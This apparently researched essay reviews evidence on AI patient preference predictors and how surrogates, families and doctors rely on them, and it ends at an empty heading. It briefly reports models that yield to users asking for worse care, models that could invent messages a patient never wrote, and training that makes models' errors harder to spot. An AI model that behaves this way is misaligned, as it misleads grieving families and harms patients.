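When an AI states how certain it is, the effect on people's confidence is clearer than the effect on their judgment. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt about a quarter of a point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the AI stated high certainty than when it stated low certainty. Neither the presence nor the type of explanation affected their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the level of detail used to show uncertainty did not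 significantly change people's confidence in a model's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that some uncertainty cues reduce over-reliance but take time and do not reliably help people rely on the right answers.

Zhu and colleagues tested tone more directly by rewriting models' justifications to express an appropriate degree of confidence. This did not help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, and neither did changing the style. Adding information from outside the original justification, such as the results of a fact check, did help. Most of the raters were language models, whose judgments agreed only moderately with those of 19 students, so the finding may not hold for people. If it does, changing "he would refuse" to "he would probably refuse" may make a family less sure without helping them notice if the prediction is wrong.

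Better models may not make wrong advice easier to resist. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, more accurate models tended to give justifications that made their errors harder to detect. A common kind of training, which teaches a model to write answers people prefer, tended to have the same effect. When one small model solved school maths problems, raters accepted some of its wrong answers before seeing a justification. Reading the justification led them to catch 72% of those errors before the model had this training, and 60% afterwards.

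### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations can also make people better at spotting mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten verbal logic questions from a law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that got six of them right. When the AI was wrong, students who saw only its answers chose the right answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for students who also read a written explanation. Explanations also raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. Students who saw a percentage for each possible answer instead of an explanation got 47% of all the questions right, compared with 72.5% for those who read explanations.

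The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. Students who read an explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors and those who saw percentages corrected 37.5%, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, 27 students solved similar puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Reading or viewing an explanation afterward barely changed their accuracy but made them more confident.

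Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why the results differ. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of solving the problem alone and the ease of accepting the answer unchecked. In their experiments, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance when the maze was easy but reduced it when the maze was hard, because checking the AI's route then took much less work than searching the whole maze. People also over-relied less when the explanation was easier to follow or when they earned more for a correct answer.

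An explanation therefore helps people resist wrong advice when checking it is easier than solving the problem unaided. A verbal argument about a verbal question meets this condition because the reader can compare each step with the text. A verbal description of a visual pattern meets it less well, although Cohen and colleagues caution that their two tasks also used different models. Some of Theta's explanations were also easy to check. One stated that skin contains more water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

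Fok and Weld list 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier research. The explanations clearly helped people using AI do better than either people or AI alone in only five of those tests. In all five, the explanation let people verify the answer.

If people can't check an answer, a one-sided explanation may persuade them even when the answer is wrong. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, an argument that the AI was right raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong ones from 54% to 58%. When participants read arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. These figures are imprecise because the groups were small, but they suggest that people can better tell right answers from wrong ones when an explanation also gives reasons to doubt the answer.

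### Two rationales for the same father

The family can't check whether the father would refuse dialysis in the way they could trace a path through a maze. They can only check the evidence for the prediction, and how easily they can do that depends on the rationale. Suppose the P4 shows "82% likely to refuse" with one of these two sentences:

- "On 14 March 2023, he wrote to his cousin that he would not want to be left on a ventilator."
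- "He valued his independence and would not have wanted to depend on a machine."

Because the sentence mentions a message about ventilators, the daughter can ask the cousin for it and find out whether her father was joking, what prompted the remark and whether he said anything different later. She may also notice that a ventilator is not a dialysis machine, and that being "left on" one is not the same as a two-week trial.

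She has nothing to check the claim about independence against. She may well agree with it, since it is true of most people. Suppose 90% of people who would refuse dialysis value their independence, and so do 80% of people who would accept it. Learning that her father values his independence should then raise her estimate that he would refuse from 50% to only 53%. If a person who would refuse dialysis was three times as likely to write the ventilator message as one who would accept it, the message should raise her estimate to 75%. The son could still repeat the claim about independence in a meeting as easily as the message, and his sister would find the claim harder to dispute.

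If the P4 already used the ventilator message to reach 82%, though, reading the message gives her no reason to be more confident than that. She has reason to be less confident if she learns something the model missed, such as that he was talking about someone else.

### Can the family read the evidence themselves?

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is unnecessary when there is direct evidence of a patient's wishes and unhelpful when there isn't. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, while discussing a right-to-die case with a close friend, Alice wrote that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself,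 because they could see that it was recent, serious and addressed to someone she trusted.

If Alice had written nothing relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer. It would rely on patterns in the other people's writing it was first trained on, and the answer might sound just as personal. Fine-tuning spreads a patient's text through the model's internal settings, and according to Marchegiani, no reliable method can trace a P4's answer back to a particular message. Showing the source of the ventilator sentence would therefore require a system that searches the father's records and links to the original. A fine-tuned model alone might write a convincing message that he never sent.

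Marchegiani also disputes some of the evidence for P4s. In the study that Earp and colleagues cite for accuracy of about 85%, the researchers put each person's interview transcript directly into the model's instructions rather than fine-tuning the model on it. She expects fine-tuning on years of messages to work less well. A P4 might also favour whatever the patient said most often. If Alice had defended her church's opposition to withdrawing life support for years and only recently confided her doubts to a friend, the older messages could outweigh the newer ones.

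Marchegiani's dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. A patient may have left thousands of small clues, none decisive alone. A model might combine them better than a relative who has time to read only twenty messages, though this needs testing. An answer based on other people's choices could also be useful if it is right more often than the family. Marchegiani objects to such an answer, even when it is correct, partly because it doesn't rest on the patient's own values. For a family that only wants to know what the father would choose, the problem is that they may mistake a general guess for personal knowledge.

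She proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead. It would search the patient's records and show relevant statements word for word, with dates and links, grouped by whether they suggest the patient would want treatment. This would make the evidence much easier to check, but it wouldn't stop people from reading too much into a quotation. Her sample results for Alice list registering as an organ donor as a sign that Alice may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a sign that she may have wanted it. Both are on topic, but neither reveals much about what Alice would choose. Alice's family could give them too much weight, as the physicians may have done with CORA's citations.

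### When the prediction sounds like the patient

A P4 fine-tuned on the father's messages could also write as if it were him. Marchegiani imagines one producing "please just let me go" or "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying" in a style the family recognizes. She argues that when there is good evidence for the prediction, the familiar voice adds emotion that makes the evidence harder to weigh. When there isn't, the voice gives a false impression that the patient's wishes are known. A model can learn how someone writes from messages about football and grocery shopping. The son might correctly think "that's exactly how Dad talks," but this would confirm only the style. Marchegiani notes that a second model could restate the output in neutral language.

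She offers no data on how relatives would react, and the experiments on explanations described above did not use the voice of someone the participants loved. It is therefore only a conjecture that a first-person prediction would persuade families more, though a plausible one, because refusing a request in what sounds like your father's voice is harder than disagreeing with a percentage. But the daughter might find the imitation grotesque and stop trusting anything on the screen, including a prediction that deserved some weight. Researchers could test this by showing relatives the same prediction and reasons in either the patient's voice or neutral language. Any difference in how far they moved towards the prediction would come from the voice, because the evidence would be identical.

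## Would family members follow a prediction or disregard it?

Most experiments on automated advice involved people with no personal tie to the patient. Family members have such a tie, which could lead them to ignore a prediction that deserves some weight. The most direct evidence, from a very small study, points that way. Other research shows that surrogates' decisions can shift considerably when a doctor changes a few words. A family that would ignore a percentage on a screen might therefore follow the prediction if a doctor presented the predicted choice as the usual one.

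### Twelve patients and their surrogates

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported a study of 12 patients and their surrogates. A model alone predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices correctly. The surrogates predicted 55.0% correctly without the model's help and 61.7% with it. These percentages fit a total of 60 decisions, five for each pair, with 49 correct predictions by the model, 33 by the unassisted surrogates and 37 by the assisted surrogates. Two of the researchers, Earp and Porsdam Mann, proposed the P4, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

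The surrogates gained four correct answers with the model's help and would have gained 16 by copying it every time. That looks like under-reliance. If a surrogate is right 55% of the time, the model is right 81.7% of the time and their errors are independent, then, starting from even odds, the model is right in about 78% of their disagreements. A surrogate who only wanted to match the patient's choice should usually have switched to the model's answer. But people who don't know how often they are wrong, or how often the model is right, have little reason to switch.

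The totals show much less about how surrogates treat wrong advice. The model made only 11 errors, so at most 11 decisions could show whether a surrogate resisted wrong advice. The table gives two invented breakdowns that fit the reported totals. Both are based on the assumptions that every decision was a yes or a no, that the surrogates faced the same decisions with and without help, and that they changed an answer only when the model disagreed.

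| | Stubborn surrogates | Pliable surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Right without help | 33 | 33 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 4 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Right with help | 37 | 37 |
| Adoption of correct advice | 15% | 56% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 100% | 0% |

A reader could not use the accuracy figures alone to tell the stubborn surrogates, who never give up a correct answer, from the pliable ones, who give up every correct answer that the model contradicts.

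Four extra correct answers out of 60 could also easily be due to chance, especially since only 12 surrogates took part. Their accuracy without the model was unusually low, too. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of earlier studies of how well surrogates predicted patients' choices, reports a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. More accurate surrogates would have had fewer wrong answers for the model to correct and more right answers that it could have led them to change.

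### What experienced surrogates say they want

Surrogates' accounts suggest why they might hesitate to follow a prediction. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Dana Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made a medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty of them had known the patient for at least two decades.

Twenty-one participants supported using a patient preference predictor (PPP) if it made surrogates more accurate. Several saw it as a starting point, and a woman who had long made decisions for her husband compared it to a road map. Another, who had decided for her father, said she would use it "not as a standard" but as something to compare with other facts. Some also thought it would remind surrogates that their role was to work out what the patient wanted. That reminder may be useful, because clinicians often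 give surrogates no guidance on their role, or conflicting guidance.

Twenty-four of the 26 interviewees, including people who were enthusiastic about a predictor, said that the surrogate should decide whether to use one. They argued that surrogates are responsible for the decision and should therefore have the authority to choose how to make it. One interviewee who wanted patients and surrogates to have control worried that compulsory use would "computerize the decision". Five interviewees feared that someone might use a predictor to deny patients expensive care, so they might well distrust a hospital's prediction that a patient would refuse treatment.

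According to the paper's abstract, all five people who rejected the tool did so because they preferred to decide by the patient's best interests, but the results section gives that reason for only two of them. Others doubted that anyone could supply accurate information about a patient with no close relatives, or feared bias against minority groups.

Five interviewees thought they personally didn't need a predictor because they already knew what the patient wanted. A man who had made decisions for his wife after a stroke said a predictor could be "a good crutch" for surrogates who had never really discussed the patient's wishes, but that he understood his wife's. In the case of the father who had a stroke, the son would probably use a predictor, while the daughter would probably refuse because she remembers what her father told her last spring.

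Whether she would be right to refuse depends on whether her confidence reflects real knowledge. Howard and colleagues cite research in which people who had known a patient for decades were often mistaken. Earlier conversations may help more than the findings of Shalowitz and colleagues suggest. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs described in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. But *Some Surrogate Decision Makers Are Unprepared or Unaware of Role* describes work by Li and colleagues in which 46% of 422 surrogates said the patient had never discussed end-of-life medical wishes with them.

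People could rely too little on a prediction simply because they are overconfident in their own judgment, even if they have no prejudice against machines. Suppose the daughter believes she judges her father's wishes correctly 90% of the time, but she is right only 68% of the time. She thinks he would accept dialysis, then sees the program's reliable estimate of an 82% chance that he would refuse. If she combines her own judgment with that estimate perfectly, she will put the chance of refusal at 34%, rather than the 68% she would reach with a realistic view of her own accuracy. Telling her more about the program's accuracy would not correct this, because she would still overestimate her own accuracy.

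The interviews are better evidence of what surrogates want than of what they would do. Clinicians referred the participants and left out anyone they thought would find the interview too stressful. No participant saw a prediction about their own relative. People who insist on having the final say could still follow a prediction when given one.

### Coming round to an AI's answer

When people considered treatment for themselves, Sim and colleagues found them much more willing to agree with a machine. The 15 participants, aged 41 to 68, first told ACPAgent which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life, and chose for or against CPR in each. After choosing, they saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, both written by GPT-4o, and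 were asked whether they agreed with its decision for them.

Before participants saw the agent's recommendations, their choices matched the agent's in 56 of 75 cases (74.7%). After seeing the recommendations, they agreed with the agent in 65 cases, which is the 86.7% agreement that the researchers report. The increase came from 9 of the 19 cases in which participants had first made the opposite choice but then accepted the agent's answer.

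The researchers had asked for participants' choices first, partly to reduce over-trust, but people still changed their minds. Some of those changes may have been improvements. A person who reads that CPR would conflict with their wish to avoid suffering may realise they had overlooked something, and nobody else can say that their new view of their own life is wrong.

Other explanations for the agreement are less favorable. The agent asked participants to agree rather than make a new choice, and some may have found either option acceptable. They had also spent the session training the agent while a researcher sat nearby taking notes, so they may have agreed partly out of politeness. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that the agent's apparent personalization may also have inflated trust.

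If developers measure accuracy by showing people a prediction and then asking whether it is right, a more persuasive program will score higher even if it predicts no better. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a language-model "co-pilot" under development in Singapore, already gives the 86.7% figure without the earlier 74.7%.

It is hard to know whether relatives would defer to a prediction as often as the participants did. The participants knew their own wishes better than any relative could, yet they deferred in nearly half of the disagreements. A daughter who is less sure of her father's wishes might defer more often, or she might defer less often because she feels she owes it to him to stand by what he told her. Kim and colleagues' experiment on factual questions offers some support for the idea that relatives would defer more often, since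 an explanation made lay people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Sim and colleagues cite experiments by Candrian and Scherer suggesting that people who face possible losses are more willing to delegate a decision to an AI, because they see it as having no selfish motives and as easier to control. The effect was stronger for decisions with a clear external standard of accuracy. The decision whether to start dialysis carries the risk of a terrible loss but has no such standard, so it is unclear from these findings whether families would delegate it. Sim and colleagues also caution that most research on delegation concerns matters such as consumer choices, hiring and financial risk. A family that suspects the hospital of trying to save money might not see its program as disinterested.

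Relatives and a program can also end up agreeing because the program changed its prediction to match their view. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests language models with messages in which the user, sometimes writing as the patient's adult child, asks for the worse of two care options. In some versions the user expresses fear or guilt, or appeals to what responsible care requires. If a conversational P4 changed its prediction after a message like that from the son, an observer would wrongly record that he had followed the prediction. A researcher measuring the program's influence on relatives therefore has to lock in its prediction before they start typing.

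### What the doctor says other families do

Doctors already tell families what other people in their position chose, much as a PPP would, and researchers have tested how this affects surrogates. In *The Effect of Emotion and Physician Communication Behaviors on Surrogates' Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Barnato and Arnold (2012) recruited 256 people aged 35 and over who considered themselves the surrogate for a parent or spouse. Each imagined that this relative was on life support in intensive care, then met an actor playing the doctor in an interactive online video.

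According to GeriPal, the relative had pneumonia, severe sepsis and a lung injury, and would have a 10% chance of leaving the hospital alive if their heart stopped and staff attempted CPR. The doctor asked the surrogate whether to attempt it. The researchers randomly varied how the doctor asked and whether the surrogate had first looked at a photo of the relative.

| What the researchers varied | Share choosing CPR |
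|---|---|
| Doctor presented CPR, or no CPR, as what most families choose | 64% or 48% |
| Doctor called the alternative "do not resuscitate" or "allow natural death" | 61% or 49% |
| Doctor described it as the patient's decision or the surrogate's | 56% or 56% |
| Doctor responded to the surrogate's emotions or did not | 53% or 59% (not significant) |
| Surrogate had looked at the relative's photo or had not | 56% or 56% |

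A doctor's remark about other families changed the share of surrogates choosing CPR by 16 percentage points. The claim each surrogate heard was assigned at random rather than drawn from a real statistic, yet surrogates tended to go along with it. A prediction such as "82% likely to refuse" is more precise and appears to be about this particular patient, so it could plausibly influence surrogates at least as much.

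The remark did not make surrogates better or worse at matching their relative's own decision. A large shift can leave accuracy unchanged if it helps about as many patients as it harms. For example, if the doctor's wording moves 16 of 100 surrogates from CPR to no CPR, and half of those 16 patients would have wanted CPR, the number of matches stays the same.

Calling the decision the patient's had no detectable effect on surrogates' choices in this experiment, although bioethicists often hope that such a reminder will lead surrogates to choose more faithfully. A casual report of what other families do had a large effect.

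### When one option is already ticked

The soft default that Wendler favours would give a prediction more influence. In the version Howard and colleagues describe, clinicians would report the prediction and also suggest following it unless the surrogate objects.

Trials of advance directives show how strong a default can be, although the participants were patients choosing for themselves. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases a form with comfort-oriented care already ticked, one with life extension ticked, or one with nothing ticked. Patients could cross out a ticked option and initial a different one. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), used the same three kinds of form with 515 seriously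 ill patients.

| Patients who returned a form | Comfort ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 trial (94 patients) | 77% chose comfort | 61% | 43% |
| 2020 trial (264 patients) | 63.5% chose comfort | 49.5% | 37.5% |

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 66% chose life extension when the form had it already ticked, compared with 37.2% when nothing was ticked.

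After patients in the 2013 trial returned their forms, a researcher phoned them, explained the default, read their choices back and offered to change them. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues suggest that many patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life and form an answer when someone asks. Some may also not have wanted to reopen a painful subject. Either way, telling people about the default after they had chosen did almost nothing to undo its effect, so a doctor who adds "but you needn't follow it" to a prediction may not remove its influence.

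In the same trial, however, 43% of the patients whose form had life extension already ticked crossed it out and chose comfort. People with firm views seem able to override a default, as a soft default should allow. But some relatives may hold firm views without evidence, or feel unsure despite having good evidence.

These trials also raise a doubt about the predictions themselves. In the 2020 trial, most patients chose comfort on one form and most did not on another. A PPP trained on the first group would predict comfort for a typical patient, while one trained on the second would predict the opposite. A prediction of 82% may therefore partly reflect how a survey asked its questions, and a family that follows it could be swayed by the wording of a form the patient never saw.

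The patients' written choices had no detectable effect on their later care. In the 2020 trial, time spent out of hospital, admissions to intensive care and place of death were similar across the groups. This is little reassurance in the dialysis case, because the family's answer would take effect the same day.

### Who wants a recommendation?

A prediction would usually reach the family through a doctor, and families differ in how much they want to hear a doctor's opinion. White, Evans and colleagues (2009), in *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome*, showed 169 surrogates of critically ill patients two versions of a filmed conversation, one with a doctor's recommendation about what to do and one without. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctor is talking to a woman whose 72-year-old father has been in intensive care for three weeks with lung failure,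 kidney failure and a stroke. He will probably die in the hospital, and he had told her that he would not want to live like this.

Fifty-six percent of the surrogates preferred the version with a recommendation, 42% preferred the one without, and 2% found both acceptable. Their reasons included the doctor's proper role, the effect on their relationship with the doctor, and whether the family would regret the decision later. White and colleagues conclude that doctors should ask surrogates whether they want a recommendation. Doctors could also ask whether they want a prediction.

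The study measured what surrogates preferred to hear, not whether a recommendation changed anyone's decision. Someone who dislikes receiving a recommendation may still follow it, and may not want to decide alone. In studies summarized in VITAS's *Physician Recommendations to Surrogates Crucial to Decision-Making near Life's End, Experts Conclude*, a hospice company's account of a research review, at most 1.2% of surrogates preferred to make the decision alone.

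Doctors' recommendations are not a neutral baseline for judging a predictor either. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on uncertain prognosis after severe brain injury, argues that a doctor's beliefs, values and style of practice strongly influence advice to withhold or withdraw life support. It cites research suggesting that doctors tend to be too pessimistic about such patients. In one study, the share of patients who had life support withdrawn within three days of admission ranged from about 30% to more than 90%.

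A family that follows a sound prediction over a pessimistic doctor may be avoiding the doctor's undue influence without being unduly influenced by the prediction. If the doctor and the prediction agree, it is hard to tell which one the family followed. An experiment could separate their effects by having the same filmed doctor support the prediction, oppose it or express no opinion.

### Grief, stress and disagreement at the bedside

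The people in these experiments were mostly calm, and many were imagining the emergency. Real surrogates often suffer badly. Howard and colleagues cite research in which nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress. We can't tell from that figure whether distressed people follow predictions more or less often than calm people do.

The best experimental evidence on emotion comes from the study by Barnato and Arnold, in which seeing a photo of a healthy spouse made participants sadder but didn't change how many chose CPR. Among the participants who had seen the photo, those whose doctor used empathic language felt more confident in their decision but were no more likely to match their relative's own choice. Empathic language might therefore make families more confident in their decisions without making those decisions more accurate. But looking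 at a photo of a healthy spouse only weakly resembles sitting beside an unconscious one, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect from real grief.

Beyond that, we can only guess. An exhausted relative might accept a prediction because it relieves them of deciding, while a grieving one might reject it because of what it implies. If a son is told that his father is 82% likely to refuse treatment, believing the prediction means accepting his father's death. He may find it much easier to believe that his father is 82% likely to accept treatment, because that lets him hope. If so, relatives would rely too much on predictions that favour treatment and too little on predictions against it. An average would hide this, as it would with doctors who already hold a medical opinion, so researchers would need to report results for the two kinds of prediction separately.

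The experiments also don't show how a prediction affects disagreement within a family, because they tested people one at a time. Howard and colleagues did interview eight of their participants in groups of two or three, and had them write down some answers before hearing the others' views because people's stated views can shift to fit the group. It is a reasonable guess that a prediction would have its greatest effect on relatives who already disagree.

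Researchers know little about how surrogates make decisions, even without a predictor. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) made that point in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia*, where they introduced a nationally representative survey experiment. They randomly varied details of a hypothetical patient, including cognitive impairment and advance care planning. Researchers could use the same method to study predictions by giving some respondents a percentage, varying whether it favoured treatment, and varying what the patient had once told the respondent. This would show whether people give a prediction less weight when they have better evidence of their own.

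## Does following a prediction shift responsibility for the decision?

Suppose the daughter in the stroke case never mentions what her father told her last spring. The doctor tells her that the program predicts he would refuse dialysis, and that the team will withhold it unless she has reason to think he would want it. She agrees, and he dies four days later. That night she tells herself that it was her father's choice and she only went along with it.

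The prediction has eased her guilt, but it has not changed her authority. The doctors would have started dialysis if she had asked. She is still morally answerable, so other people can fairly ask for her reasons and criticize them. If her brother learns about the remark and asks why she kept quiet, "the computer said he'd refuse" is a weak answer. The prediction has not moved legal liability to the program either. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany generally requires proof that a doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. The doctor owed the father that duty before anyone ran the program and still owed it afterwards.

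People use "responsibility" for all four of these things, and researchers can fail to distinguish them too. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), an experiment on legal decisions made with AI, acknowledges that its measure of responsibility combined judgments that are not equivalent. A hospital that wants to relieve families of guilt needs to distinguish them, because a daughter who feels that the decision isn't hers may stop doing the things that only she can do, such as mentioning the remark.

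### The relief of reporting a wish

David Wendler told Kusterbeck that surrogates feel responsible for the patient's death if they withhold treatment, and feel bad about putting the patient through burdensome care if they don't. He hopes his soft default would let a surrogate with no firm evidence rely on the prediction "instead of feeling completely responsible for the decision".

Interviews with surrogates give this hope some support. Braun, Beyth and colleagues (2008), in *Voices of African American, Caucasian, and Hispanic Surrogates*, held eight focus groups with 44 people who had made decisions for seriously ill older veterans in Houston. All but one were women, and about half were patients' wives. They described an enormous burden, which was worse when they were unsure of the prognosis or of what the patient wanted. One compared it to sitting on the jury in a murder trial. They also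 worried that relatives would blame them for a wrong decision.

The surrogates who knew what the patient wanted, by contrast, felt that the patient had already decided and that they were only passing the decision on. "I'm more or less an enforcer," one said. Another was glad not to have had to decide.

Braun, Naik and McCullough (2009) built on these interviews in *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making*, where they distinguish reports from genuine decisions. In their example of a report, Mr H has a progressive nerve disease and has said many times that he never wants to be on a ventilator. When he becomes delirious, his wife tells the doctor what he said and explains that she is carrying out his wishes. In their example of a decision, Mrs F has lung cancer and is already on a ventilator, and she and her husband have never discussed medical care. He asks the doctors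 to do everything while he comes to terms with her death. Braun, Naik and McCullough think such requests are sometimes a way of coping with the burden of deciding.

Mr H's wife could report a decision he had made, but Mrs F had made no decision for her husband to report. If a program showed that she was 82% likely to refuse, he could report only an estimate of what she would have decided. Braun, Naik and McCullough reserve the term "report" for cases that meet a high standard of evidence, for instance where the patient spoke directly about life-sustaining treatment and the surrogate is very sure of the patient's wishes. An 82% prediction falls well short of that, since 18 in 100 patients with that figure would accept. If a P4 found a clear written statement from Mrs F, however, her husband could report her own words.

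The interviews also can't show that a prediction would bring the same relief. Surrogates who knew the patient's wishes may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how openly the family talked about death. And their relief may have come from knowing the patient had decided, rather than from being more certain about the answer.

Some relief would still be justified. If the daughter lies awake fearing that she let her father die because she was tired of hospitals, it should comfort her that a reliable program with no information about her tiredness gave the same answer. Surrogates who have done nothing wrong often feel terrible, and easing that feeling is a benefit. The relief becomes a problem if it depends on believing that she had nothing to decide.

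Doctors can also relieve surrogates by taking on part of the burden. In cases like Mr H's, Braun, Naik and McCullough would have the doctor take responsibility for the final decision, based on the patient's preferences and the surrogate's assent. Kon (2012), in *Difficulties in judging patient preferences for shared decision-making*, argues that doctors must be willing to bear some of the burden of difficult decisions, and at times most of it. He cites US studies in which about 1 in 10 people wanted the doctor to make the major decisions. Without prompting, the Houston surrogates also named trying a treatment for a limited time as a source of relief. The two-week trial of dialysis might therefore ease the daughter's burden without any prediction. If she shares the decision with a doctor, her brother can also ask the doctor for reasons.

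### Living with a decision nobody can check

In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox argue that a P4 can never take on the ethical responsibility of a value judgment about treatment. They contrast it with diagnostic software, whose answers can at least be checked afterwards. Many end-of-life decisions can't be checked this way, so the people who make them have to "bear—and live with" the moral responsibility. Starke and Jox fear that surrogates, professionals and even patients will defer to a machine to escape the distress of that responsibility, especially if developers describe the machine as the patient's "digital twin".

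They are right that a program can't answer for a decision. It can generate reasons, but nobody can reproach it if they are bad. The lack of a later check on the prediction is a weaker argument against using a program, because people are responsible for how they decide even when the outcome is known. A surgeon who operates recklessly has done wrong even if the patient recovers. Likewise, the daughter acts responsibly if she tells the doctor about the remark, asks what the program left out and then follows the prediction, although she will never know whether she was right. If she keeps quiet about the remark, she hasn't acted responsibly, even if the prediction was correct.

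Misplaced relief is harder to correct because no one can check the decision against what the patient would have wanted. A daughter who agreed too readily will probably never learn anything that makes her reconsider. For the same reason, a daughter who decided with great care will never get confirmation that could end her doubts.

Earp and colleagues would use hospital policy to keep final responsibility with surrogates and the medical team. Such a policy can settle who has authority, and it can make someone answerable in practice if it names the person who has to give the family reasons. But it can't ensure that this person exercises any judgment. In the diagnostic experiments, clinicians had the final say over their answers and still often adopted wrong advice. None of those experiments tested a hospital policy on preference predictions, but they give little reason to expect that formal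 authority alone would prevent deference.

A policy that keeps doctors responsible could even make them defer more to the program, if they expect more blame for a mistake when they reject its advice than when they follow it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this expectation is correct, at least for medical questions.

### Whom do mock jurors blame?

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 lay people. Participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, which in one of the two cases was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also read the scan, whether it had found the bleed, and whether participants learned the system's error rate.

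The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story included no AI, compared with half when the AI also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI found it.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein says such information also increases sympathy for radiologists who contradict the AI.

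Jurors may also care whether a radiologist who disagreed with the AI had read the scan before seeing its result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a follow-up in which 282 participants read about the same missed bleed. The AI had flagged the scan in every version. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. As AJMC (2026) notes, it is unknown whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

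These experiments concern diagnosis. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied a treatment decision. The researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants read about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

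Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants, including German physicians. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than those of lay people. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
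|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose they gave, while giving the larger dose lowered it by only 0.68. US adults therefore seemed to care more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard. In the repeat, going against the AI lowered the rating from US adults by 0.42 points, perhaps because attitudes had changed or the two samples differed. All four groups gave lower average ratings to the doctor who went against the AI, but the differences for German adults judging the larger dose and German physicians judging the standard dose were small enough to be due to chance.

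None of these participants judged a doctor who had disagreed with a prediction about a patient's wishes, and they might treat that doctor differently. In the scan experiments, the AI had found a real bleed. In the chemotherapy story, the harm that followed a rejected recommendation suggested that the AI had been right. No similar evidence could show that a preference prediction had been right, so jurors might be slower to blame a doctor who set it aside. But they might also rely on the prediction more, because they would have no scan to look at and "82% likely to refuse" could be the only figure in the file.

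### What a doctor risks by disagreeing

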